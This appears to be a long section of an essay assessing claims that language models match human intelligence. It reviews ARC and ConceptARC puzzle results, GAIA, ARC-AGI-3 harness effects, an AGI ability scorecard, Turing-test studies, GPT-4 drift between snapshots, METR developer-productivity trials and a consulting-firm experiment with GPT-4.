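          Example 1     Example 2     Test

Before    3 3 0 0       2 2 0 0       0 6 6 0
          3 0 0 5       0 0 7 7       8 0 0 0
          0 0 0 0       0 0 7 7       8 8 8 0

After     3 3 0 0       0 0 0 0          ?
          3 0 0 0       0 0 7 7
          0 0 0 0       0 0 7 7
```

In the first example, one shape stays and the other disappears. The rule could be to delete the shape on the right, the shape with the higher number, or any shape with only one cell. The second example rules out all three, because the shape that disappears is on the left, has the lower number and has two cells. The simplest rule that fits both examples is to keep the larger shape. In the test grid that is the shape made of 8s, so the answer has 0 0 0 0 in the top row, 8 0 0 0 in the middle and 8 8 8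 0 at the bottom.

Chollet found that people could solve most ARC puzzles without practice. *H-ARC* (2024), the largest study of how well people solve them, collected 15,744 attempts at 800 of the puzzles. People averaged 64% on the harder public half, so the puzzles are harder for some people than their reputation suggests. Language models did far worse. When several groups tested them on some of the puzzles in 2023, the models typically got about 10–12% right at best.

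### GPT-4 on ConceptARC

Low scores on hard puzzles can hide partial ability. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, therefore made a set of easier puzzles based on 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles, each with three test grids. A solver that gets most of a concept's puzzles right probably understands the concept, because a trick that works on one puzzle is unlikely to work on all of them.

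GPT-4 and 415 people had up to three guesses at each grid. People averaged 91% overall, and between 83% and 97% on each concept. GPT-4's scores ranged from 3% on extracting objects to 33% on "center". The human average leaves out 67 people who gave nonsensical explanations or failed very simple puzzles, but the gap is far too large for their exclusion to explain.

GPT-4 also did worse than the program that won an ARC contest in 2020, which got 52% right. That program searches through combinations of 142 grid operations that its author wrote by hand, and it can't do anything else. Its author said he didn't feel it brought general intelligence any closer. Solving ARC puzzles evidently doesn't require general intelligence, so a high score would not be proof of it. GPT-4's low score is more interesting because GPT-4 had no such operations built in and had to rely on whatever general ability it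 had.

Sam Bowman, a language-technology researcher at New York University who also worked for Anthropic, objected that the test was skewed against GPT-4 because people saw coloured pictures while GPT-4 received rows of numbers. A vertical line is obvious in a picture, but in text it becomes a digit that appears once in each row, with other digits in between. He thought even a model that was very good at this kind of reasoning would probably have failed.

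*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) reports the same research group's tests of GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The group also gave the text version clearer instructions and a solved example. Its score on the whole set of puzzles rose to 33%, from 19% or 25% with the earlier prompt, depending on the settings. On the 48 simplest puzzles, people got 95% right, the text version 65–69% and GPT-4V only 23–25%.

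Mitchell and colleagues concluded that neither version could form abstractions robustly at a human level. That accurately describes how the two versions performed, but the experiment doesn't resolve Bowman's objection. The pictures replaced one obstacle with another, because GPT-4V often could not describe the grids correctly. A person who reasons well but has very blurred vision would also do badly on these puzzles.

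### Right answers from unintended rules

A later study, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), tested three reasoning models on ConceptARC. It asked each model for its rule as well as the answer grid, to separate finding the rule from drawing the answer. OpenAI's o3 got 77% of the grids right when the tasks were given as text, slightly more than the 73% that people got on their first guess. It got about 6% right when the tasks were given as images, or 29% if it could run computer code.

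The rules the models stated support Bowman's objection. With images and code, o3 gave the intended rule on 40% of the puzzles but got only 29% of the grids right. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the intended rule on 23.5% and the right grid on 5.8%. Both models often understood puzzles they failed, which a score based only on the grids would miss.

With text, by contrast, the scores overstated how often the models found the intended rule. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that worked for an unintended reason, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the rule was to remove the top and bottom shapes. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removed the first two. Its rule fitted the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary labels, and the rule gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The comparison with people is rough,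 because their explanations were missing or too unclear to classify for about 19% of their correct grids. People might also use such shortcuts if they saw only numbers, but nobody has tested this.

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it. To avoid this problem, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built a program that generates new puzzles and used it to make 1,600, each with ten test grids. They tested only models whose parameters anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

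Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign that the models struggle to be consistent, but it can also be read more favourably. If a model had a 63% chance of solving each grid, independently of the others, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time (0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). A share of over 20% would mean that the best model often found a rule that worked on all ten grids, and that its mistakes were concentrated in the remaining puzzles. The models' internal activity also grouped puzzles by the operation involved, such as moving or recolouring a shape, even when the puzzles looked quite different.

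### Everyday questions that need tools

ARC puzzles are deliberately remote from ordinary life, whereas *GAIA* (2023) contains about 450 questions like those someone might give to an assistant. Answering one may require searching the web, reading a file or an image, and combining the results. The steps are familiar, but the solver has to work out which ones to take. Every question has a single clear answer, which makes scoring easy.

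*MMAC-Copilot* (2024), a paper about a system that coordinates several AI agents, lists the early scores. People averaged 91%, while GPT-4 got 4% on its own and 14.6% with plugins, which are add-ons for tasks such as browsing the web. Difficulty made little difference to people, who got 94% of the easiest questions and 87% of the hardest. GPT-4 with plugins got 30% of the easiest and none of the hardest.

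The testers helped GPT-4 get its plugin score by choosing suitable plugins by hand for each question, so the paper that introduced GAIA calls the score an "oracle" estimate. But GPT-4 did better with other software, scoring 24% as part of a system called FRIDAY. Part of the gap between GPT-4 and people was therefore due to a lack of good tools, but most of the gap remained.

Two years later the gap was much smaller. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 64.8% on GAIA's 165 public questions. The comparison is approximate, because GPT-4's score comes from the private questions and newer models may have been trained on the public ones.

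### From still puzzles to games

No AI system did well on the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, until the end of 2024. That year's competition offered $600,000 for a score above 85%, and the best entry got about 54%. In December, Chollet and his colleagues tested a pre-release version of o3 on 100 other unpublished puzzles. It solved 76% with reasoning effort set low and 88% with it set high. Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough".

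In 2019, François Chollet speculated that a program with human-level scores on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He warned that this might prove as mistaken as earlier hopes that chess programs would lead to general ability. The warning looks justified, since the released version of o3 solved fewer than a third of the easier ConceptARC puzzles when given them as images.

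Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize organisation, which has since published two harder versions of the test. The table shows how scores have changed. The systems did not all attempt the same puzzles or have the same computing limits, so small differences in score mean little.

| Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Winner of the 2020 contest | 21% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Language models in 2023 | about 10–12% |
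| ARC-AGI-1 | Pre-release o3, December 2024 | 76–88% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry, 2025 | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | System by the company Poetiq, 2025 | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Best model at launch, March 2026 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9% |

Chollet's definition is about efficiency, which scores alone don't measure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the series, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, judging by their costs.

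The third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), was a bigger change. It replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and reach it. Chollet had complained in 2019 that his own puzzles were too static, because real problem-solving usually means trying something, seeing what happens and trying again.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people who were also new to the game. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. Although people can solve every game, the typical person doesn't solve them all. OpenAI estimated from the records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

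### Why the harness matters

GPT-6 Astra has two very different scores because ARC Prize ran it in two harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its task, tools and memory during a test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the problem the official harness caused for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private chain of thought after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

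Under the original settings, the model lost its reasoning after each move and kept only a list of moves and a few notes. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and the software summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now reports results with two setups. Its standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7%.

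Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol had used the standard harness, and admitted that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same mistaken comparison. The fair comparison is 7.8% with 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in a few months.

The standard harness is better for comparing models, but the adapter's score seems more relevant to the fourth premise. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier, and anyone using Astra at work would normally leave its memory features on. Still, ARC Prize reasonably argues that a truly general system should be able to manage with its own notes, and Astra lost more than a third of its score when it had to.

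### Why ARC Prize did not call it general intelligence

With the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human median on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even a model that could finish the games would need to explore much more than a person. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By ARC Prize's measure, Astra had matched people on efficiency.

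But it did not claim that Astra was an AGI. It had already said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. Its main reason concerns the word "any", since the games all have a narrow format, fixed rules and a definite end. The same action in the same situation always has the same result. Work is rarely like that. A manager may have to decide what the goal should be, and the same proposal may please one client and annoy another.

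*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the broader criticism that Chollet's tests may measure a talent for one class of puzzle. ARC-AGI-1 gives this some support, because a program made of hand-written grid operations could outscore GPT-4 on puzzles of that type. The criticism is weaker against Astra's result, since Astra is a general-purpose model that also does well in mathematics and programming.

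Counting actions measures how much experience a player needs in a new game, but it ignores what the player already knew, which Chollet's formula takes into account. David needed less practice than Carla at the card game and still had the lower score. Astra's training may have included a huge number of games and puzzles, and developers had months to study the public examples. Nobody has measured Astra's prior knowledge, so its result shows that it can learn unfamiliar games in very few moves, but not that it is more intelligent than people in Chollet's sense.

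GPT-4 could sometimes find a rule it had never seen, and the test format understated its ability by an unknown amount, but it scored far below people on every test of this kind. But the claim that language models in general can't learn unfamiliar tasks is now much harder to defend.

### A scorecard of ten abilities

Researchers can also check how far a model's ability extends by testing many separate abilities and looking for gaps. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points out of 100, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of how human mental abilities fit together.

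| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4's best mark was for general knowledge, which helps explain how it could do so well on professional exams and so badly on ConceptARC. Its zero for reasoning looks too low, because it solved some unfamiliar puzzles. Each broad ability is split into narrower ones that earn points in blocks, so a model can have a little of an ability and still get nothing. In working memory, for example, GPT-4 got full marks for text and none for sound or images, for a total of 2 points out of 10.

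The zero for storing long-term memories is the gap that matters most for whether AI can replace people. Like GPT-4, GPT-5 failed to learn from experience. The memory features that helped Astra with ARC-AGI-3 preserve its reasoning within a game, which is different from getting better at a job over several months.

Critics have mostly attacked the equal weights. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) gives the example of a system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for storing memories. Its speed earns it 9 points, which partly offset the points it loses for being unable to remember anything new. He doubts that such a system could count as generally intelligent.

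*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) considers averages that give more weight to a model's weaknesses. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, so a single score near zero pulls the result towards zero. On memory retrieval, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 67% for fluency and 0% for avoiding invented facts. The ordinary average of those scores is 33.5%, while the geometric mean is about 0.1% (not exactly zero, because the calculation replaces the zero with a very small number).

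Whether the geometric mean or an ordinary average is better depends on what the total is for. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to form new memories but still reason well. Few people would say that they had no intelligence, yet their score would be near zero with the geometric mean. However, they would also find it very hard to keep most jobs, and an ordinary average would hide the reason.

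## First impressions and evaluation over time

Most people formed their opinion of GPT-4 by typing in a few questions or reading conversations that others had posted, rather than from tests with altered exam problems or coloured grids. Such opinions can be too high or too low, and long experience with a model does not always correct them.

### Judging by one good answer

In *What Will Transformers Transform?* (2023), the roboticist Rodney Brooks traced the problem to how we judge people. When we see someone do one thing well, we guess what else they can do, and the guess is usually good. Anyone who can explain a contract clearly can also work out why a table won't fit in a car. Brooks argued that we make the same guess about a program, although the range of things it can do may be "extraordinarily narrow, in a way that would never happen with a person". In one of his examples, a conversation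 about a table that didn't fit in a car because "it" was too small, ChatGPT answered that the table was too small and agreed that a smaller car might help.

He also gave an example from his own work, when he was moving an old program to a Mac with a new type of processor and couldn't get one part to run. ChatGPT gave him a fluent explanation of several paragraphs, which began by naming the new machine. The method it described was right for his old Mac but wrong for the new one. A human expert who wrote that well about the problem would almost certainly have known which machine the method was for.

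This argument is about how people judge a program, so it holds regardless of how capable GPT-4 was. Brooks also made a much stronger claim, that GPT models cannot reason and have no model of the world. His evidence was a handful of ChatGPT failures, at least some of which predate GPT-4. Judging a system's general competence from a few answers is equally risky whether those answers are good or bad.

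Brooks partly conceded this. He listed decades of AI techniques that people had hailed as the start of human-level intelligence, and pointed out that scepticism would have been right every time. He then asked whether he was just cynical out of habit now. He quoted Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that people tend to overrate something new at first, then undervalue it once they discover its limits.

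### Polished answers to easy questions

*GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them* (2023), a blog post by a programmer with almost 50 years' experience, gives reasons why GPT-4 in particular was easy to overrate. The model wrote well, and readers take good prose as a sign of good thinking. It could also do stunts, such as explaining economics as a dialogue between Oscar Wilde and a South Park character, and people shared the best ones widely.

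The chat window made first impressions even less reliable because it encouraged the questions least likely to expose GPT-4's weaknesses. A new chat has no background, so people tended to ask for summaries or short explanations, and GPT-4's training data contained many examples of both. They rarely began by asking for a detailed engineering plan for their company's software, because the model would first have to learn about the software.

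To expose GPT-4's limitations, the programmer asked it for three numbers that form a prime when written one after another. Its answer was 2, 3 and 7, with the claim that 237 is prime, although 237 = 3 × 79. When asked whether that was correct, it acknowledged the error and offered 231, which is also divisible by 3. The problem is easy for anyone who thinks about the combined number before choosing the three.

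The post also uses the old puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, one at a time. The goat can't stay alone with the cabbage or the wolf, so it has to cross first, and GPT-4 solved this version. In the changed version, the cabbage can't stay with either of the others, but GPT-4 still took the goat first. It apologised and repeated the mistake through several rounds of hints, then tried the wolf. The programmer saw this as strong evidence that GPT-4 was not doing anything much like reasoning.

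But the changed puzzle is just the original with the goat and the cabbage swapped. When the programmer opened a new chat and called the three items a bleem, a fleem and a gleem, GPT-4 solved it correctly. It could evidently apply the solution to new names, and the familiar word "goat" had caused its mistake. Anyone who had read only the failed conversation would have underestimated the model.

A user could also underestimate GPT-4 by asking for a short answer. The programmer asked it to count the letters in "Afghanistan", the zodiac signs and the people who had walked on the Moon, and to add up the three results. GPT-4 worked through the parts and correctly answered 11 + 12 + 12 = 35. When the programmer told it to reply with only a number, it got the sum wrong on every try. This is less likely to happen with reasoning models. The post gives few examples, and the programmer sometimes needed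 two or three attempts to find one, so they don't show how often GPT-4 failed in these ways.

### Microsoft's early experiments

In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence: Early experiments with GPT-4* (2023), Microsoft researchers called GPT-4 an early and incomplete AGI. They had spent far longer with the model than an ordinary user. But they relied heavily on demonstrations, which can show that a model is able to do a task but not how often it succeeds. For instance, GPT-4 gave a sensible answer to their stacking puzzle, but not to the version with other objects that Melanie Mitchell tried.

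The paper also reported serious failures. In a passage quoted in *GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them*, the researchers wrote that the model lacked planning, working memory and the ability to backtrack. They blamed its "local and greedy process" of choosing the next word, and concluded that it wrote fluently but struggled with complex problems that need more than one pass. The blog post gave nearly the same diagnosis and concluded that GPT-4 was a long way from human-level intelligence, so the two disagreed more over how to label GPT-4's abilities than over what it could do.

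Outsiders could not properly check the demonstrations because the researchers had used an early version of GPT-4, and anyone who tried the same prompts after the launch was testing a later one. If the answers were worse, the researchers might have been lucky, or the model might have changed. Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the researchers' conclusions. According to Brooks, a Microsoft executive revealed that the company's search engine, Bing, had been running on GPT-4 before the model's release.

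### What five minutes of chat can show

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a more formal way to judge a machine by conversation. In his test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine that both claim to be human. If judges can't reliably tell which is which, the machine passes.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, have run Turing tests on several language models. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported a public online version. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), they recruited 500 people and gave each judge five minutes with one partner, either a person or a program. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used Turing's original format, in which the judge talks to a person and a program at the same time and picks the human.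 All three studies included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could spot an obvious machine.

| Test | Partner | Judged human |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, public online test | GPT-4 with its best prompt | 49.7% |
| 2023, public online test | GPT-3.5 | 20% |
| 2023, public online test | People | 66% |
| 2024, one partner, 5 minutes | GPT-4 | 54% |
| 2024, one partner, 5 minutes | GPT-3.5 | 50% |
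| 2024, one partner, 5 minutes | ELIZA | 22% |
| 2024, one partner, 5 minutes | People | 67% |
| 2025, two partners, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 playing a character | 73% |
| 2025, two partners, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 without a character | 36% |
| 2025, two partners, 5 minutes | ELIZA | 23% |

The percentages from 2024 and 2025 are on different scales, because a judge in 2024 could call every partner human, while a judge in 2025 had to choose between two. GPT-4.5's 73% in 2025 therefore means that judges picked the real person only 27% of the time. That is a much stronger result than GPT-4's 54% in 2024, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance and clearly below the score for people. The judges who took GPT-4 for a person were not just guessing, though, since their average confidence was 73%.

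It is less clear what the models were good at. The 2024 prompt told GPT-4 to act like a young person who wasn't taking the game seriously, use slang, make spelling mistakes, and not know too much, especially about maths and languages. GPT-4 therefore had to hide the knowledge behind its exam scores to pass for human. GPT-3.5 did about as well with the same prompt, although OpenAI had reported its bar exam score as some 80 percentiles below GPT-4's. Judges in 2024 also seldom cited knowledge or reasoning for their verdicts. These made up only 10% of the reasons they gave, compared with 43% for writing style and 24% for social or emotional qualities such as humour.

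The games were also too short for much testing. The median game in 2025 lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages, and in most games the judge made small talk. The results show that GPT-4.5 could stand in for a stranger in a brief chat, which matters for fraud and perhaps for some customer service, but eight messages are too few to find out whether a system can finish a piece of work or catch its own mistake an hour later. Jones and Bergen think that passing the test gives at best probabilistic support for intelligence.

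In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave transcripts of Turing tests to new judges, who were less accurate than the original judges at telling humans from AI and did worse than chance overall. This is a reason for caution about posted conversations with GPT-4, since readers can't ask questions of their own.

### The March and June versions

By the summer of 2023, many regular users were convinced that GPT-4 had become worse. The blogger Simon Willison (2023) doubted it and thought people were more likely noticing flaws now that the novelty had worn off. OpenAI denied degrading the model.

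In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4. In the first version of their study, they asked the model whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

All 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "not prime", without doing any mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor made this objection in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March snapshot nearly always answered "prime" and the June one nearly always answered "composite". In most cases the models did not do the divisions. The March snapshot would list the possible divisors correctly, then state that none of them worked without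 checking. The fall in accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4% was mostly a change in which answer the model guessed.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task, and this part of their reply looks too strong. In the final version of their study, Chen and colleagues used 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. If the March snapshot again got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got

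2 × 84.0% − 97.6% = 70.4%

of the composites right, which is impossible for a model that nearly always says "prime". The choice of numbers may explain the conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, so theirs were hard to recognise. A number such as 4,315 gives itself away by its last digit. If the final study included many numbers of that sort, the March snapshot could have recognised those and guessed "prime" for the rest.

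The final study also covers other tasks, on which GPT-4 sometimes improved.

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Counting "happy numbers", asked to work in steps | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Counting "happy numbers", not asked to | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Easy programming problems, answer run exactly as given | 52% | 10% |
| The same answers with formatting marks removed | 52% | 70% |
| Questions needing several Wikipedia searches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
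| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Putting an answer in square brackets as instructed | 99.5% | 0.5% |

A happy number reaches 1 if you repeatedly replace it with the sum of the squares of its digits. For example, 19 gives 1 + 81 = 82, then 64 + 4 = 68, then 36 + 64 = 100, then 1. Prompting GPT-4 to work in steps raised the March snapshot's score on happy numbers by 56.6 points, but the June snapshot's by only 3.2. Without that prompt, the two snapshots scored about the same. The June version seems mainly to have stopped following the instruction to write out its working.

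In the programming test, the June version wrote better code but wrapped it in marks for displaying code on a web page, which a computer can't run. Similarly, the result for Wikipedia searches in March was 1.2% because the software around the model rejected answers in the wrong format, including some correct ones.

These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but its abilities probably had not. A company doesn't repeat the long first stage of training for an update, and the cheaper training that follows can bring out an ability or suppress it. They also admitted that the distinction between behaviour and ability may not reassure users. A firm whose software runs GPT-4's code automatically would have seen 90% of those programs fail in June, even though the code was better.

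The medical questions matter most for the exam argument. GPT-4's score on them fell by only about four points between March and June, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Up to 8.2% of the answers could have gone from right to wrong, and up to 4.0% from wrong to right. Two snapshots with nearly the same exam score can therefore make different mistakes, and someone who had learned in March which answers to distrust would have had to relearn this in June.

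### Experienced users and their own speed

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, studied programmers to check whether people who use a model every day for real work judge it accurately. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on the large software projects in the study. Most had used language models for tens or hundreds of hours.

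The trial worked as follows:

1. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, averaging about two hours each, and predicted how long every task would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI tools on that task.
3. They did the work, usually recording their screens, and reported the time it took, including any changes a reviewer asked for.
4. At the end, they estimated how much AI had changed their speed.

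Across 246 tasks, the average time with AI was 19% longer than the average time without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. At that rate, work that takes 100 minutes without AI takes 119 minutes with it. The developers had predicted 76 minutes, and afterwards they believed it had taken 80. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted about 61 or 62.

The developers mainly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the trial didn't measure GPT-4's usefulness. AI also had an unusually hard job in this setting, because the developers already knew their projects very well and the projects had high standards. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI slows developers in general. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" the more robust finding. The developers still misjudged the speedup after weeks of practice with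 the tools, so their error wasn't a first impression. They hadn't timed the same kind of work with and without AI, so they had nothing to compare their impression with.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI now reduced the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. It reduced the new developers' time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero.

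METR doesn't trust these figures, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose AI halves the time for four out of ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20%, but if developers hold back those four, the trial will show no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the problem. METR thinks AI was speeding developers up by early 2026 but calls its data very weak evidence of by how much.

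Surveys avoid this problem but still have the original one. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group studied, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

### What a longer evaluation needs

An evaluation that lasts months needs a fixed snapshot of the model, or nobody can separate changes in the model from changes in the test. Narayanan and Kapoor could check the prime-number result because OpenAI still offered both snapshots and Chen's team had shared its data. People who used GPT-4 through ChatGPT could not return to the March version. Willison complained that the platform changed every few months in undocumented ways.

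Evaluation over time also needs repeated runs, because the same snapshot can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 an opinion survey, 27% of its answers changed between March and June. To check how much answers varied by chance, they also compared two runs of each version. The March runs disagreed on 2.8% of the questions and the June runs on 7.0%, so chance alone could not account for the change.

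The questions should be new, to avoid contamination. For their programming test, Chen's team chose problems whose first public solutions dated from December 2022, more than a year after most of GPT-4's training text. But new questions are not enough if a model can earn full marks by always giving the same answer, as it could with the 500 primes. Testing several wordings of each question would also help, since a change in the prompt can look like a change in ability. In an October talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed prompt sensitivity, construct validity and contamination as three hard problems in evaluating language models.

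Finally, people with no stake in the result should be able to run the tests themselves. This was impossible with the version of GPT-4 used for *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, and it is now difficult with any version. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025 but kept it available for longer through the API, which lets other software send requests to a model. A user's list in *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives 26 March 2026 as the end date for the March 2023 snapshot. The June 2023 snapshot and a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, left the standard API on 23 October 2026.

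OpenAI says that developers may sometimes be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. Without such an arrangement, outside researchers can't give GPT-4 new problems and have only the answers it has already given. They could still collect some of the missing human results, for example by giving people the base-9 sums that GPT-4 did in 2023 and comparing the scores.

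## From answering questions to doing a person's work

The last premise of the argument from exam scores is that anyone who has the ability can do the work. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can normally also remember yesterday's meeting and question an instruction that makes no sense, but an employer can't take these other abilities for granted in a language model. How much they matter depends on what it means to "replace" a worker.

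### Three meanings of "replace"

Replacing a person can mean doing one of their tasks, doing their job, or doing whatever they could learn to do. A model replaces a paralegal at summarising documents if nobody has to redo its summaries. It replaces her in her job if the firm can give it her whole workload for a year, including the parts missing from her job description. To replace her in the broadest sense, it would also have to learn the firm's accounts or a new area of law when the firm needed it, as she could.

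People can lose their jobs even if a model can do only some of their tasks. If ten paralegals each spend 40% of their time on summaries and a model takes these over, the remaining work would fill six jobs. The firm might dismiss four people, or keep all ten and take on more cases. Employment figures alone therefore don't show whether a model can do all of a job's tasks, some of them, or none.

"Replace human intelligence" suggests the broadest meaning, but there is hardly any direct evidence about it. A good test would give a model and some new employees the same training for an unfamiliar job and compare them after several months. The ARC-AGI-3 games test quick learning, but each game is short. The studies below cover tasks and, in a few cases, something closer to a job.

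### What a job adds to an exam

A job usually demands at least five things that exams leave out or test only lightly:

- Finding the problem. A bar exam question supplies the relevant facts and asks something specific about them. A client may bring a box of letters and not know which ones matter.
- Long sequences of steps. The multiple-choice half of the bar exam has 200 questions in six hours, or 1.8 minutes each, and a mistake in one does not affect the next. In a lawsuit, a deadline missed in March can ruin the work done in June.
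- Memory of earlier work. An experienced employee knows what the firm tried last year and why it failed. GPT-4 carried nothing over from one conversation to the next.
- Noticing errors. GPT-4 passed the bar exam with about a quarter of its multiple-choice answers wrong. A lawyer who is wrong that often, and can't tell when, is dangerous to clients.
- Answering for the result. A client can sue a lawyer, and a court can punish one.

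Unlike the rest of the work, taking responsibility for the result isn't an ability. A model could do flawless legal work and still need a person to sign it because the law requires a human signature. That requirement would limit how far the model could replace lawyers, but it wouldn't be evidence about the model's intelligence.

### Consultants who used GPT-4

The best-known experiment on GPT-4 at work involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's non-managerial consultants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) is the final published account of the experiment. The first version came out in September 2023, and the consultants used GPT-4 as it was at the end of April 2023. Ethan Mollick, who had defended GPT-4's exam scores, was one of the researchers.

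Each consultant first did a similar task without AI, to measure their starting level. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on how to write prompts.

About half of the consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. This involved 18 tasks, such as listing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had tested the tasks beforehand to make sure GPT-4 could do them well from simple prompts.

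The other half had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most growth potential, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if someone just pasted in the material.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe launch: quality out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
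| Shoe launch: share of tasks finished | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe launch: time to reach the last task | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |
| Brand case: right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand case: time taken | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Brand case: quality of the argument out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The gains on the shoe launch are large, and they remained when product and industrial design students with experience in footwear marked the same answers. GPT-4's advantage was slightly bigger with these graders, but it was smaller, at 12% to 14%, when they judged only how creative the individual shoe ideas were.

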